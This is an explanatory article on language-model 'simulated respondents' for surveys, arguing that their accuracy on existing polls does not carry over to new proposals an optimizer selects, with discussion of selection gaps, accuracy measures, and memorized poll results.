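# Simulated survey respondents: accuracy on existing polls versus accuracy on new, optimized proposals

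## Simulated respondents and their use in choosing proposals

A simulated respondent is a language model that a researcher has prompted or trained to answer survey questions as a particular person or type of person would. A simulated panel, which researchers often call a silicon sample, is a group of many such respondents whose answers are combined into one figure. Researchers at Brigham Young University introduced the method under that name in 2022, using GPT-3, and companies including Gallup and Colgate-Palmolive have since tried versions of it.

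Simulated respondents are attractive mostly because they are cheap and fast. A poll of a thousand people takes days or weeks, while a model can return a thousand answers in minutes. Researchers can therefore ask a simulated panel about far more things than they could put to the public, including newly written proposals. A proposal here is any text that people might be asked to approve, such as a policy, a consensus statement or a rule for how an AI system should behave. A program can write many versions of a proposal, show each one to the panel and keep the version with the highest approval. Whether that version's approval figure is believable is a separate question from whether the panel does well on ordinary polls, though the two are easy to confuse.

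### Building the respondents

The cheapest method is to prompt a language model with a demographic description of a person. For *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) wrote short first-person backstories giving a person's ideology, party, race, sex, income and age. Each text stopped where the person's answer would come, and GPT-3 supplied the answer by continuing the text. The researchers based the backstories on real participants in large US surveys, including three waves of the American National Election Studies, and simulated one respondent for each human one. The idea is that a model trained on text from many sorts of people has picked up many patterns of opinion, and that the backstory selects one of them. Argyle and colleagues use the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely those patterns match the real groups. They add that fidelity to a group does not imply that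 the model can simulate a specific individual.

A more detailed prompt can aim to simulate a specific person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. They then put each transcript (6,491 words on average) into a prompt with an instruction to imitate that person. They compared these simulated respondents with others whose prompts contained demographics alone, a short self-description, the person's survey answers, or both the interview and the survey answers. In every case they withheld the person's answer to the question they were testing. The prompts with both the interview and the survey answers did best on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, while those with the self-description did no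 better than those with demographics alone.

The remaining method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on survey data. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on other participants' answers to the same questions it would face, it beat all the prompted versions on that survey. But this kind of fine-tuning requires people who have already answered the question, and no one has done so for a proposal that a program has just written. Anyone testing such a proposal has to use a simulated respondent that extrapolates from other material.

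### From answers to an approval figure

Write s(x) for the simulated approval of a proposal x: the share of the simulated panel that approves it. For a panel of backstories,

s(x) = Σ w_b · p_b(x)

where p_b(x) is the model's probability that a person with backstory b approves x, and w_b is the weight of that backstory in the population. The weights matter because the people whose writing fills a model's training data are not a cross-section of any electorate. Argyle and colleagues dealt with this by drawing the backstories from a nationally representative survey. That repairs the mix of people. It does nothing for the p_b(x), and they say plainly that the method works only as long as the model gets the opinions of each type of person right.

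Most researchers never see p_b(x). They call the model once per backstory, treat the reply as one draw from that person's possible answers, and count the replies. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a case where this fails. The model gave the same answer in all 200 repeated calls, although it correctly gave the distribution as 70% to 30% when prompted for the whole distribution at once. Suppose every backstory in a panel has a 60% chance of approving some rule. Averaging the probabilities gives 60% approval, but if each simulated respondent always returns its most likely answer, the count gives 100%.

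Other choices also change the figure. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of them: the model, its temperature (how much randomness goes into its replies) or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and the way of sampling answers on the rating scale. Some teams don't ask for a rating. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive in which the respondent replies in free text and software converts the reply into a spread of ratings by measuring its similarity to a set of reference statements. s(x) therefore depends on how the panel was built, and a second team could honestly report a different number for the same proposal.

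Making the panel larger reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct errors in how the model represents public opinion. With 1,000 independent answers and approval near 73%, the standard error from sampling is about 1.4 percentage points, and 10,000 answers would cut it to under half a point.

### Three uses

One use of simulated respondents is to estimate what share of the public holds some view today. Gallup is testing respondents that the AI company Simile builds from interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's survey panel. But Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, state that Gallup will not include simulated responses in its published population estimates or use them to replace direct measurement in its tracking research.

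Pre-testing is a more modest use, in which simulated respondents help weed out weak drafts of a question, advertisement or policy before real people see the rest. Argyle and colleagues recommended roughly this when they suggested exploring hypotheses with simulated respondents before paying for human subjects. Proposals in marketing research have also mainly concerned pre-tests and pilot studies. A wrong answer wastes a little money, and the human study that follows will usually reveal the error.

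Finally, the panel can guide an optimizer, meaning any procedure that generates or edits proposals and keeps those with the highest simulated approval. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained language models on feedback from simulated audiences, for instance to write product descriptions that sell. *TextBO* (2025) searches for text that pleases a population of simulated personas, and acknowledges that the personas may not share real people's preferences. It argues that replacing people with personas amounts to changing the population, like moving the test from New York to Jakarta, provided that the search sees only overall scores and that a text's score does not depend on which program wrote it. This is a reasonable defence of using personas to compare search algorithms, but not of using them to predict what real people would approve.

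Suppose a company uses simulated respondents to choose a rule for how its AI assistant should handle political questions. One draft has the assistant set out the main positions without giving its own view, and another lets it give an opinion if the user asks twice. A program writes 1,000 such drafts and tests each on a simulated panel of US adults. The number of drafts compared, here 1,000, is the search size, n. 73% of the simulated panel agrees with the best draft, and the company is inclined to adopt it and announce that nearly three quarters of the public would agree.

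### Rules for AI systems that the public would accept

Some of the people most drawn to this kind of search think AI companies should not be writing such rules alone. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) gathered preferences from real members of the public through Polis, an online deliberation platform, turned them into a written "constitution" and fine-tuned a language model to follow it. But applying a constitution means settling a very large number of small cases, and no public will review them all.

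That bottleneck is the starting point of Jan Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, which the alignment researcher, then at OpenAI, published on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Leike begins from deliberative democracy, in which a small group of randomly chosen citizens, a mini-public, studies a question, argues about it and reaches a decision. He puts the cost of a reasonably representative mini-public at hundreds of thousands of dollars, which makes it hopeless for the millions of judgements that go into training a model. His alternative has four steps:

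1. Collect questions that turn on values, such as how a chatbot should respond to a culturally or politically sensitive request.
2. Pay people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on them with the help of AI assistants, and record the discussions. Each participant also writes a page or two on the experiences that shaped their views.
3. Fine-tune a language model to imitate each participant, given that background text.
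4. For a new question, let copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, and combine their conclusions by a vote or some other rule.

He imagines a button beside each ChatGPT reply that lets users object to it. Pressing the button would start a simulated mini-public to judge whether the reply was appropriate. If the verdict went against ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers and then be used in training.

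Leike offers this as a cheap approximation to democratic decisions, not a replacement for them. He wants continual checks against real people, expects worse performance on cases unlike the training data, and warns against relying on the simulation for important decisions. He thinks agreement with the decisions of actual mini-publics is the measure closest to what matters, but it is also the most expensive to obtain. His simulated public judges a reply that already exists and does not search for a winning text. Optimization enters if a company trains a model on enough of these verdicts, because the training then favours whatever replies the simulated public likes. The human review that Leike places in between has to catch the replies that real people would not like.

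*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested whether simulated people deliberate as real ones do, using records from America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 registered voters answered the same questions before and after balanced briefings. On five items about the opposing party, the voters became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points on a scale of 0 to 10. Simulated versions of them in GPT-5.1 became more hostile, by 0.50 points. Three other models moved in the right direction but five to seven times too far, and a fifth model barely moved. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, shifting the wrong way on 12 of 47. The simulated respondents had only demographic prompts, not the training on recorded deliberations that Leike's third step calls for, so the result is stronger evidence against using demographic prompts alone than against his proposal.

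Generative social choice goes further by making the search for proposals part of the method. Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, normally from a fixed list of options. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) instead use a language model to write new statements and to predict, from what each participant has written, how well any statement would suit that person. One of the method's two basic operations, the generative query, is a request for the statement, out of all possible statements, that maximizes the r-th highest predicted utility in a group. With 100 people and r = 51, that is the statement that makes the 51st highest predicted utility as high as possible. Fish and colleagues prove that a process built from these operations represents people fairly if the predictions are perfect. They treat the accuracy of real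 predictions as a separate question for experiment, and they tested their final statements on a new sample of people.

An earlier DeepMind system, described by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, did a small search of this sort. It wrote 16 consensus statements for a group and chose the one with the highest predicted welfare, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new language model makes compromises*.

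Gallup is interested in the same capacity for reasons unrelated to rules for AI. Marlar and Ritter think simulated respondents might be used to test how different groups would react to "novel stimuli" before anyone pays for full data collection. They also plan to measure how much accuracy falls as questions get further from the topics of the original interviews, and report that early results were encouraging, particularly for questions close to those topics.

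### The inference and the argument against it

The company's reasoning in the example is roughly that, because the panel matches known polls to within a few points, a proposal it rates at 73% would get about 73% from the public.

Let a(x) be real approval, the share of the actual population that would approve x if asked. The simulation error is then

e(x) = s(x) − a(x)

and it is positive when the panel is too favourable. For the draft that the optimizer picks, this error has a name of its own, the selection gap. If 61% of the public would in fact approve the company's winning draft, the selection gap is 12 points. The case for expecting such gaps goes like this:

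1. Researchers measure the accuracy of simulated panels on existing surveys.
2. The model may have memorized some of those surveys, because their questions or results were in its training data (contamination).
3. The proposals that an optimizer produces are new, so no result exists for the model to have memorized, and they may be unlike anything in the surveys.
4. The optimizer selects them because their simulated approval is high.

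Therefore the measured accuracy does not bound the error on the proposals that win.

The argument shows only that the 73% figure cannot be assumed to be as accurate as the panel's predictions of existing polls. The winning draft may still be popular, and it may be better than the other 999. If s(x) and a(x) rise together at all closely, the winner is probably better than a draft picked at random, which might be enough for a company that only wanted a decent draft to take to real people.

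The argument draws on two literatures. One examines how well simulated respondents reproduce surveys, and how much of that success is memory. The other examines overoptimization, in which a system pushes a proxy score so far that the quantity it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Most of that work concerns reward models, which are trained on human judgements to score another model's outputs. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) comes closest to stating the whole argument, though it studies advice rather than polls. It warns that agreement with people on existing replies does not establish reliability under optimization. In its test, one language model, Gemma, chose the best of 64 replies in each of 256 situations, and a second, Qwen, scored the same choices. By Qwen's scores, the gain in closeness to the persona was only 28% of what Gemma's scores indicated,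 and the discrepancy grew with the number of candidates. Both judges were models, so the test measures how much two proxies diverge under selection, which is suggestive but is not a comparison with people.

Selection would inflate the chosen draft's score even if nothing had been memorized and the drafts were no stranger than ordinary poll questions. Suppose that all 1,000 drafts have the same real approval, 62%, and that the panel is exactly right about 990 of them and 11 points too high on the other ten. Its average error is then only about a tenth of a point. But the optimizer picks the highest-scoring draft, so it is certain to return one of the ten that score 73%, and the selection gap is 11 points.

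If the panel were guaranteed to be within three points on every possible draft, that guarantee would also cover the draft the search selects. Survey-replication accuracy, the closeness of simulated answers to the published results of past surveys, provides no such guarantee. It is usually an average over questions chosen for other reasons, and a good average still allows a few large errors of the sort that an optimizer finds.

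## What accuracy on existing surveys measures

When a company calls its simulated panel accurate, it may mean that the panel's totals match a poll's, that the panel predicts particular people's answers, or that its results correlate with real results across questions. A panel can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Only the first applies directly to simulated approval, s(x), but many of the best-known results use the other two.

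### Errors in the totals

The simplest measure is the average error on response shares. Given m survey questions with known results, a researcher finds the gap between the simulated and the real share on each question and averages the sizes of the gaps:

mean absolute error = (1/m) · Σ |s(q_i) − a(q_i)|

The vote predictions in Argyle and colleagues' study, which introduced silicon samples, show why that formula uses absolute values. GPT-3 gave the Republican candidate 39.1% of the two-party vote in 2012, 43.2% in 2016 and 47.2% in 2020, while the real survey respondents reported 40.4%, 47.7% and 41.2%. The mean absolute error is 3.9 points, but the mean signed error is under 0.1 points because the overestimate in 2020 nearly cancels the underestimates in 2012 and 2016.

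From 2012 to 2020, the share of simulated respondents who voted the same way as their human counterparts rose from 85% to 89%, and the correlation between the two sets of votes rose from 0.90 to 0.94, but the error in the total grew from about 1 point to 6. Much of the individual agreement was easy to get because the backstories included party identification. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans but between 53% and 62% for pure independents, where tossing a coin would give about 50%.

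For questions with more than two answers, researchers usually compare whole distributions. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and real shares, which equals the fraction of respondents who would have to change their answers to make the two distributions match. Earth mover's distance also measures how far along the scale they would have to move, so mistaking "agree" for "strongly agree" counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for "strongly disagree". On a yes/no proposal, total variation distance is the size of the simulation error, |e(x)|. Neither distance gives the direction of the error. This is a serious omission here because an optimizer favors proposals that the simulation makes look too popular and passes over those it makes look unpopular.

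Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared GPT-4o-mini with the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 US adults. They chose 84 questions on political issues and split the public into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. For each group, they either had the model answer 20 times as a member of it or asked for the group's whole distribution of answers at once. When they asked for the distribution, the predicted mean was off by an average of 14.7% of the response range, which is nearly 15 percentage points on a yes/no question, and the worst prediction was off by 85%. Simulating individuals added about another 10 points of error.

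These are errors for small groups, and some would cancel in a national total. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model by current standards. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a total variation distance of 0.061 on opinion surveys for Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, when its prompt included example answers. That would be about six percentage points on a yes/no question. But low distances can be easy to reach. On a separate set of held-out questions, using the national figure as the prediction gave a distance of 0.056, compared with 0.045 for the system built for that project.

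### Predicting individuals

Individual-level accuracy is the share of people whose answers the simulation gets right. A simulation can do better on this measure and still be much further off on the total. Suppose that 61% of the public would approve the company's draft rule. A panel in which everyone approves predicts 61% of individuals correctly, but its total is 100% approval. A panel that assigns approval at random to 61% of its members predicts only 52% of individuals correctly, but its total is exactly right.

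People don't always repeat their own answers, so some researchers divide a simulation's accuracy by the rate at which people do. The best-known result of this kind, from an earlier version of the paper by Park and colleagues, is that simulated respondents built from two-hour interviews predicted participants' General Social Survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants repeated them two weeks later. This does not mean that 85% of the predictions were right. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) compares that result with roughly 70% for simulations built from demographics alone. The current version of Park and colleagues' paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports the raw figures in the middle column below. The right-hand column divides each by 79.5%.

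| Prediction for each person | Answers matched | As a share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

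The interviews clearly help. But a method that gives everyone the same answer already scores 75%, so the gain from 75% to 87% is a better measure of their contribution than the full 87%. Dividing by retest consistency is also fair only when scoring predictions of individual answers. If a tenth of the sample switches from yes to no and another tenth switches from no to yes, a fifth of the answers have changed but the approval share is the same. Respondents' inconsistency therefore doesn't excuse an error in s(x).

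Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, argue that a model's accuracy on individual answers means little unless it is compared with that of simple predictors fitted to real answers. They made this comparison for four models given demographic prompts, using the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. One of the simple predictors was a table of the most common answer among people with the same demographics. No model beat the best simple predictor on either survey. On the World Values Survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best predictor, although they reproduced the overall distributions of answers reasonably well.

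### Why 85% and 0.20 can both be right

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulated versions of real people ("digital twins") from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 pre-registered studies on subjects from privacy to luxury goods. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was only 0.197.

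Peng and colleagues reported an individual accuracy of 0.748 in the same project, using a measure that gave partial credit for near misses. A twin that answered 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scored 0.833. Random answers scored 0.629 by this method, a prompt with no information about the person scored 0.734, and one with demographics alone scored 0.746.

The earlier interview study reported a much higher correlation, but Park and colleagues calculated it across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question. Almost everyone prefers clean drinking water to parking fines. A simulator that reproduces only this shared preference will get a good correlation across questions for nearly any person, but its answers won't show which people support parking fines more than most. Peng and colleagues measured whether the twins'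 answers identified those people.

A company that wants to know s(x) needs only the average answer. The two projects can be compared directly on this, because both report the gap between the simulated and real means in standard deviations of the human answers. Peng and colleagues found an average gap of 0.35, which they note is about as accurate as asking ten people. Park and colleagues found 0.31 with demographic prompts and 0.16 with interviews and survey answers combined. On a yes/no question with approval near 61%, a gap of 0.35 is about 17 percentage points and a gap of 0.16 is about 8. So even the better panel, at its typical error, could not distinguish 61% approval from 69%.

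The remaining difference probably depends largely on how closely the background material relates to the question. Park and colleagues gave the model a person's other answers from the same survey, while the twins had to extrapolate from personality tests and economic puzzles to subjects such as news consumption. In Park and colleagues' sample, the interviews that helped so much with survey attitudes did not improve predictions of how people would behave in economic games with real money. They say that an interview about fashion would help little with a question about exercise.

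### Replicating effects

Other studies simulate experiments, which measure how responses differ between two versions of a text or scenario. This is closer to what an optimizer needs. Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) simulated 156 published experiments in psychology and management. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They also returned significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Each figure is the highest among several models, so the two may come from different models.

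A simulator that finds effects nearly everywhere can easily achieve a high replication rate, provided it gets the direction right. In a comparison of two drafts, a null effect in people means that the public likes both equally, and a simulator with a false-positive rate near 83% would usually show one of them as better.

The correlation between simulated and real effect sizes was about 0.5 in Cui and colleagues' set, against about 0.85 in the 70 survey experiments that Ashokkumar and colleagues studied. A correlation doesn't change if every simulated effect is too large by the same factor, or if every approval figure is ten points too high. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 across five experiments, even though their best prompted simulation overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. Part of that inflation arises because simulated answers vary too little, and effect sizes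 are measured relative to that variation. A company can therefore publish a badly wrong figure from a panel with an excellent correlation.

### Polls are easier to rank than drafts

A good correlation might still seem enough for choosing among drafts, since choosing only requires the right order. The trouble is that correlations depend on how different the things being compared are. Suppose that real approval varies across polls with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the panel's error is unrelated to it and has a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between simulated and real approval is then

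r = σ_a / √(σ_a² + σ_e²) = 20 / √(400 + 25) ≈ 0.97

where σ_a is the standard deviation of real approval and σ_e that of the error. Now take 1,000 drafts of a single rule, whose real approval varies by only 5 points. The same error gives 5 / √(25 + 25), or about 0.71. Statisticians call this range restriction. The panel is exactly as accurate as before, but it has a harder job.

If approval and error both follow normal distributions, the panel will rank two randomly chosen polls correctly 92% of the time, and two randomly chosen drafts 75% of the time. If the drafts differ by only 2 points, which is quite plausible for rewordings of one rule, the correlation falls to 0.37 and the panel ranks them correctly 62% of the time.

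This calculation may understate how well the panel ranks drafts. If its estimates of how people feel about chatbots and politics in general are off, they will be off in the same direction for all 1,000 drafts, which doesn't change the drafts' order. Suppose this shared error has a standard deviation of 4 points and the error specific to each draft has a standard deviation of 3, for a combined standard deviation of 5. Among drafts that vary by 5 points, the correlation is then 0.86, and the panel orders 83% of pairs correctly.

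Replicating ordinary polls reveals little about how much of a simulated panel's error is specific to one draft of a question, because pollsters normally ask a question in only one wording. One experiment offers unfavorable evidence for simulated panels. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* describes how Schröder and colleagues (2025) made small edits that changed the meaning of moral scenarios but left most of the words the same. People changed their judgements, while the language models tended to give nearly the same ratings as before. If a panel fails to react to an edit that matters to people, it has an error specific to that draft, as large as the reaction it missed.

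### The choice of questions and settings

Average error also depends on which questions are averaged, and pollsters chose most of them. They ask about things already in the news, in short, conventional wording, and repeat the same questions for years. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports that a simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party voters preferred for Congress. On subjects that were new to polling or had drawn little attention, the error reached 12.8 points. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the answer, but the pattern is unsurprising.

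If a simulated panel is typically off by 2 points on familiar questions and by 13 on unfamiliar ones, its average error will be 3.1 points on a benchmark where 90% of the questions are familiar and 11.9 points on one where only 10% are. Both averages are correct, but a draft rule for an AI assistant is more like the unfamiliar questions.

The simulator's settings raise a similar problem, because researchers choose those too. In *The threat of analytic flexibility*, Jamie Cummins used 252 combinations of settings such as model and temperature, each defensible on its face, to simulate the same 85 people answering two psychological scales. The correlation between the two scales was 0.26 among the real people, while the simulated estimates ranged from −0.26 to 0.71. The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, with detailed demographics and one question at a time. Raising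 the temperature to 1.5 changed the estimate to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 changed it to zero.

A team that tuned its simulator on this dataset would have picked the combination that gave 0.24 and could have truthfully reported that it was almost exactly right. But the result gives no reason to expect that combination to do well elsewhere. Cummins found no significant relation between how closely a setup matched the distribution of answers on one scale and how closely it matched the distribution on the other. He also found that setups that did well on one kind of measure often did badly on another. With only 85 simulated people, sampling alone moves a correlation by about 0.1, so part of the spread he found is noise. That noise is another reason to distrust the tuned simulator, since any part of its advantage that came from luck won't carry over to the next question.

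So a simulator tuned on known polls has already been selected for agreement with those polls before any optimizer uses it. The usual remedy is to choose the settings on one set of questions and measure accuracy on another. Tuning was less likely to inflate the measured accuracy in Park and colleagues' study than in most, because they chose their settings on 64 of their 1,052 participants, from options that did not differ in accuracy.

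### What a good average establishes

A simulated panel should usually have to reproduce known survey results, such as opinion on abortion or gun control, before anyone trusts it on a newly written rule. This test at least rules out the worst panels. But ranking drafts does not strictly require low average error, because a panel that is ten points too favourable to everything would fail the test and still put the drafts in the correct order. Any use does require simulated approval to move with real approval across whatever is being compared, and a good record on existing polls is some evidence that it does.

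Hullman and colleagues accept simulations as a way to decide which hypotheses or designs to test on people next. They reject them as a substitute for people in confirmatory research, because simulations that match human responses in one setting may still be systematically biased in a related one. By that standard, the company may use its panel to pick a few drafts for a real survey, but not to announce that 73% of the public agrees.

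An average error limits how many errors can be large. If a panel's mean absolute error over a set of questions is 3 points, at most a quarter of those questions can have errors of 12 points or more, since any larger fraction would push the average above 3. With the same average error over 1,000 drafts, 250 could still be wrong by 12 points. And the company doesn't know that its drafts have the same average error, because the 3-point average was measured on questions that pollsters wrote.

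## Memorized polls and inflated accuracy

AI companies train language models on enormous amounts of published text, which may include poll results. When a simulated panel correctly estimates that 61% of Americans favor a policy, the model may have inferred the figure from broader patterns in American opinion or reproduced it from a poll in its training data. A validation study would count either as a success, but only the ability to infer opinion from broader patterns would help with a newly written rule.

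### What a model may have read

A test is least informative when the model was trained on the poll's published result. A model trained on text that gives "61% favor, 37% oppose" beside a question can reproduce those figures without representing anybody's opinions. Its accuracy on that question is then no evidence of its accuracy on questions whose results weren't in its training data.

The problem is much less serious if the model has read only the question, because it still has to predict the answers. A panel may do slightly better on wording the model has seen before than on a fresh draft. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) cites a similar case in arithmetic, where a model could reliably solve (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31. Still, a match on a question whose results were never published is a real prediction.

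Commentary is harder to trace than the polls themselves. In another test that Ludwig and colleagues cite, researchers gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, corporate earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict the companies' risks. It mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases. The model was using knowledge of the following year, which it could have picked up without ever reading the calls. Similarly, a model that has read a few articles about how much voters hated a tax bill can closely estimate the level of support without having seen any poll on it. Searching the training data for the poll question would not find those articles.

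A model may also have seen results for close variants of a question. Pollsters ask some questions every month for years, and a model that has read fifty past readings of presidential approval can get close to the next one by repeating the last. This is a reasonable method that a political scientist would also use. But although a match of this kind is good evidence that the model can predict the next reading, it is poor evidence that the model can predict answers to a question unlike any asked before.

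Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions from a January 2026 survey on which at least one of two models came within 5 points of the real answers. Some, such as Trump's approval rating and satisfaction with the country's direction, are questions pollsters have asked many times. But the list also includes questions about pausing visa applications from people in 75 countries and whether immigration officers may cover their faces at work. Pollsters can't have asked those many times before, so repeating old poll results is unlikely to explain every success.

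The model's training data will contain no poll results on the company's draft rule on political questions, and probably none on a close variant. It may contain polls about trust in AI and some commentary on chatbots and bias, which would help somewhat, but much less than the material on presidential approval helps with that question.

### The no-leakage condition

Ludwig and colleagues, who are economists, worked out exactly when a model's measured error can stand in for its error on a wider population of texts. They call the requirement "no training leakage". In their framework a researcher collects some texts, has the model predict an outcome for each one and averages the losses, meaning the penalties for wrong predictions. Apart from a division by the number of texts, the measured figure differs from the true one by

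E[ Σ D_r · (q_r^(T|D) / q_r^T − 1) · ℓ_r ]

Here r runs over all the relevant texts, D_r is 1 if the researcher sampled text r and 0 otherwise, and ℓ_r is the model's loss on r. Each text is either in the training data or not, and q_r^T is the probability of r's actual status. The term q_r^(T|D) is the same probability given that the researcher sampled r.

The bracket is zero when the researcher's choice of a text carries no information about whether the model trained on it. In practice the choice often does, because researchers and AI companies draw on the same public archives. The test then contains too many texts that the model has seen, and the model makes smaller errors on those. Ludwig and colleagues compare this to omitted variable bias, the distortion in a regression when an unmeasured factor is related to both the cause and the outcome.

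If questions are of only two kinds, leaked and unseen, the expression reduces to

measured error − error on new questions = (p_test − p_new) · (L_leaked − L_unseen)

where p_test and p_new are the shares of leaked questions in the test and among the new questions, and L is the average error on each kind. Suppose the model has seen the results for 70% of the test questions and is off by 2 points on those, while it is off by 9 points on the rest. The reported error is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1 points. None of the new questions has leaked, so the panel will be off by 9 points on them. The report of 4.1 is perfectly accurate as a description of the test.

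The difference also disappears if p_test equals p_new, even when the model has memorized a lot, which is why random sampling works. Ludwig and colleagues give the example of a researcher who has every economics paper published from 2000 to 2020 and wants to know how well a model predicts citation counts from abstracts. If she tests it on a random sample, the sample will contain about the same proportion of memorized papers as the whole collection, so the average error will be right for that collection.

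To apply the idea to simulated people, Hullman and colleagues suggest defining a finite set of scenarios and collecting human answers for a random sample of them. The scenarios could, for instance, vary the number of players in an economic game and the money each one has. Manning and Horton did this in 2025, using one part of the sample to choose the best prompts and another to estimate accuracy. Their estimate is valid even if the model had memorized some of the scenarios.

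A company could copy this design. Five topics, four ways of responding and ten exceptions make 200 possible rules. Polling people on a random 30 of them would give a fair estimate of the panel's average error on all 200. But that estimate applies only to the listed rules, and an optimizer that can write freely will soon produce a rule with an exception not among the ten. The well-known polls usually used for validation are even less representative of future drafts.

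### Asking the model to recite

The most direct check for contamination is to give a model the first half of a text and see whether it can complete the rest. When Ludwig and colleagues tried this on 10,000 descriptions of bills introduced in Congress between 1973 and 2016, GPT-4o completed 344 of them word for word. They also asked it to predict from the description alone whether each bill had passed, and it was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate.

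Ludwig and colleagues attribute that accuracy to leakage. The recitations are good evidence that GPT-4o had read the bills, but the accuracy figures add little to that evidence. Only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so always predicting failure would have been 92.6% accurate for the House and 94.0% for the Senate. A model can be heavily contaminated without scoring visibly higher on a particular test.

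When told to ignore any information from after the bill's introduction, the model still recited 330 descriptions. With financial news headlines, the same kind of instruction seemed to make matters slightly worse, raising the number of exact completions from 60 to 73 out of 10,000. Telling simulated respondents to forget the polls is therefore not a reliable fix.

Testing whether a model can recite a text can wrongly suggest that the text was in its training data, or fail to detect that it was. One bill that Ludwig and colleagues use as an example would revise the boundary of Crater Lake National Park in Oregon, and a model trained on some geography might finish that sentence without having been trained on the bill. More often, the test will miss a text that was in the training data. Ludwig and colleagues point out that a model can benefit from a text that it cannot reproduce exactly.

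In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires while playing real Lithuanian employees. They scored each model on how well it reproduced the structure of the human data, including correlations between items and differences between groups, and separately tested whether it could recite the 68 items. No model recited more than 4.7% of them, and how much a model recited was unrelated to its score.

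This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence against contamination. The employees took standard questionnaires first published in English or Dutch, so a model could have learned an item's content without learning its Lithuanian wording. Recall was also so low everywhere that any relationship with the score would have been hard to detect. Most importantly, the probe tested recall of the questionnaire items, which a model could memorize without having seen the 263 employees' answers.

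Asking a model for the published percentages would test for memorization more directly, but the answers would be hard to interpret. A model, like a well-informed person, could guess that about 60% of Americans favor something without having seen the poll.

### Comparing results across a training cutoff

Another approach is to compare a model's error on surveys conducted before and after its training data ends. The training data can't contain the results of the later surveys, so a jump in error on them suggests that memorization improved the model's accuracy on the earlier ones.

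Argyle and colleagues' vote predictions offer a small test of whether memorization inflates accuracy, but they cover only three elections, too few to settle the question. OpenAI released GPT-3 several months before the 2020 election, and the error in the Republican share was largest for that year, which is consistent with contamination. However, most of the increase in error came between 2012 and 2016, and both of those results were available for training. Some elections are also harder to predict than others.

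More questions help, but it takes many. Suppose the size of the error has a standard deviation of 8 points across questions, and a researcher has 20 questions from before the cutoff and 20 from after it. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 8 × √(2/20), or about 2.5 points, so contamination would have to change the average by roughly 5 points for the test to detect it reliably. Even then, the difference might arise because the later questions are harder, for instance because they concern newer events.

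Researchers also need to know a model's training cutoff. If the developer has published the weights, the release date is enough, because nothing can enter those weights afterwards. Ludwig and colleagues warn that closed models such as GPT and Claude offer no such assurance, because their developers don't disclose the training data and may keep updating the models. Testing a model can also leak the questions, if researchers send them to a company that later trains on what its users submit. Ludwig and colleagues cite an estimate that 263 benchmarks may have reached OpenAI this way.

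Pew ran its simulations soon enough to avoid most of these problems. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that Pew surveyed real people on 23–30 March and 20–26 April 2026, and began simulating the same people the day after each survey ended. Pew had already been using the model, Claude Opus 4.6, earlier in March, so the survey results could not have been in the model's training data unless Anthropic changed the model in between.

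Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports an average error of 12 points across these two surveys and the January one, even though each prompt included the person's answers to 71 questions from an earlier survey. That is a poor result for a strong model with detailed profiles. But it doesn't show how much memorization had inflated the accuracy of earlier panels, because Pew did not run the same simulation on surveys that could have been in the model's training data.

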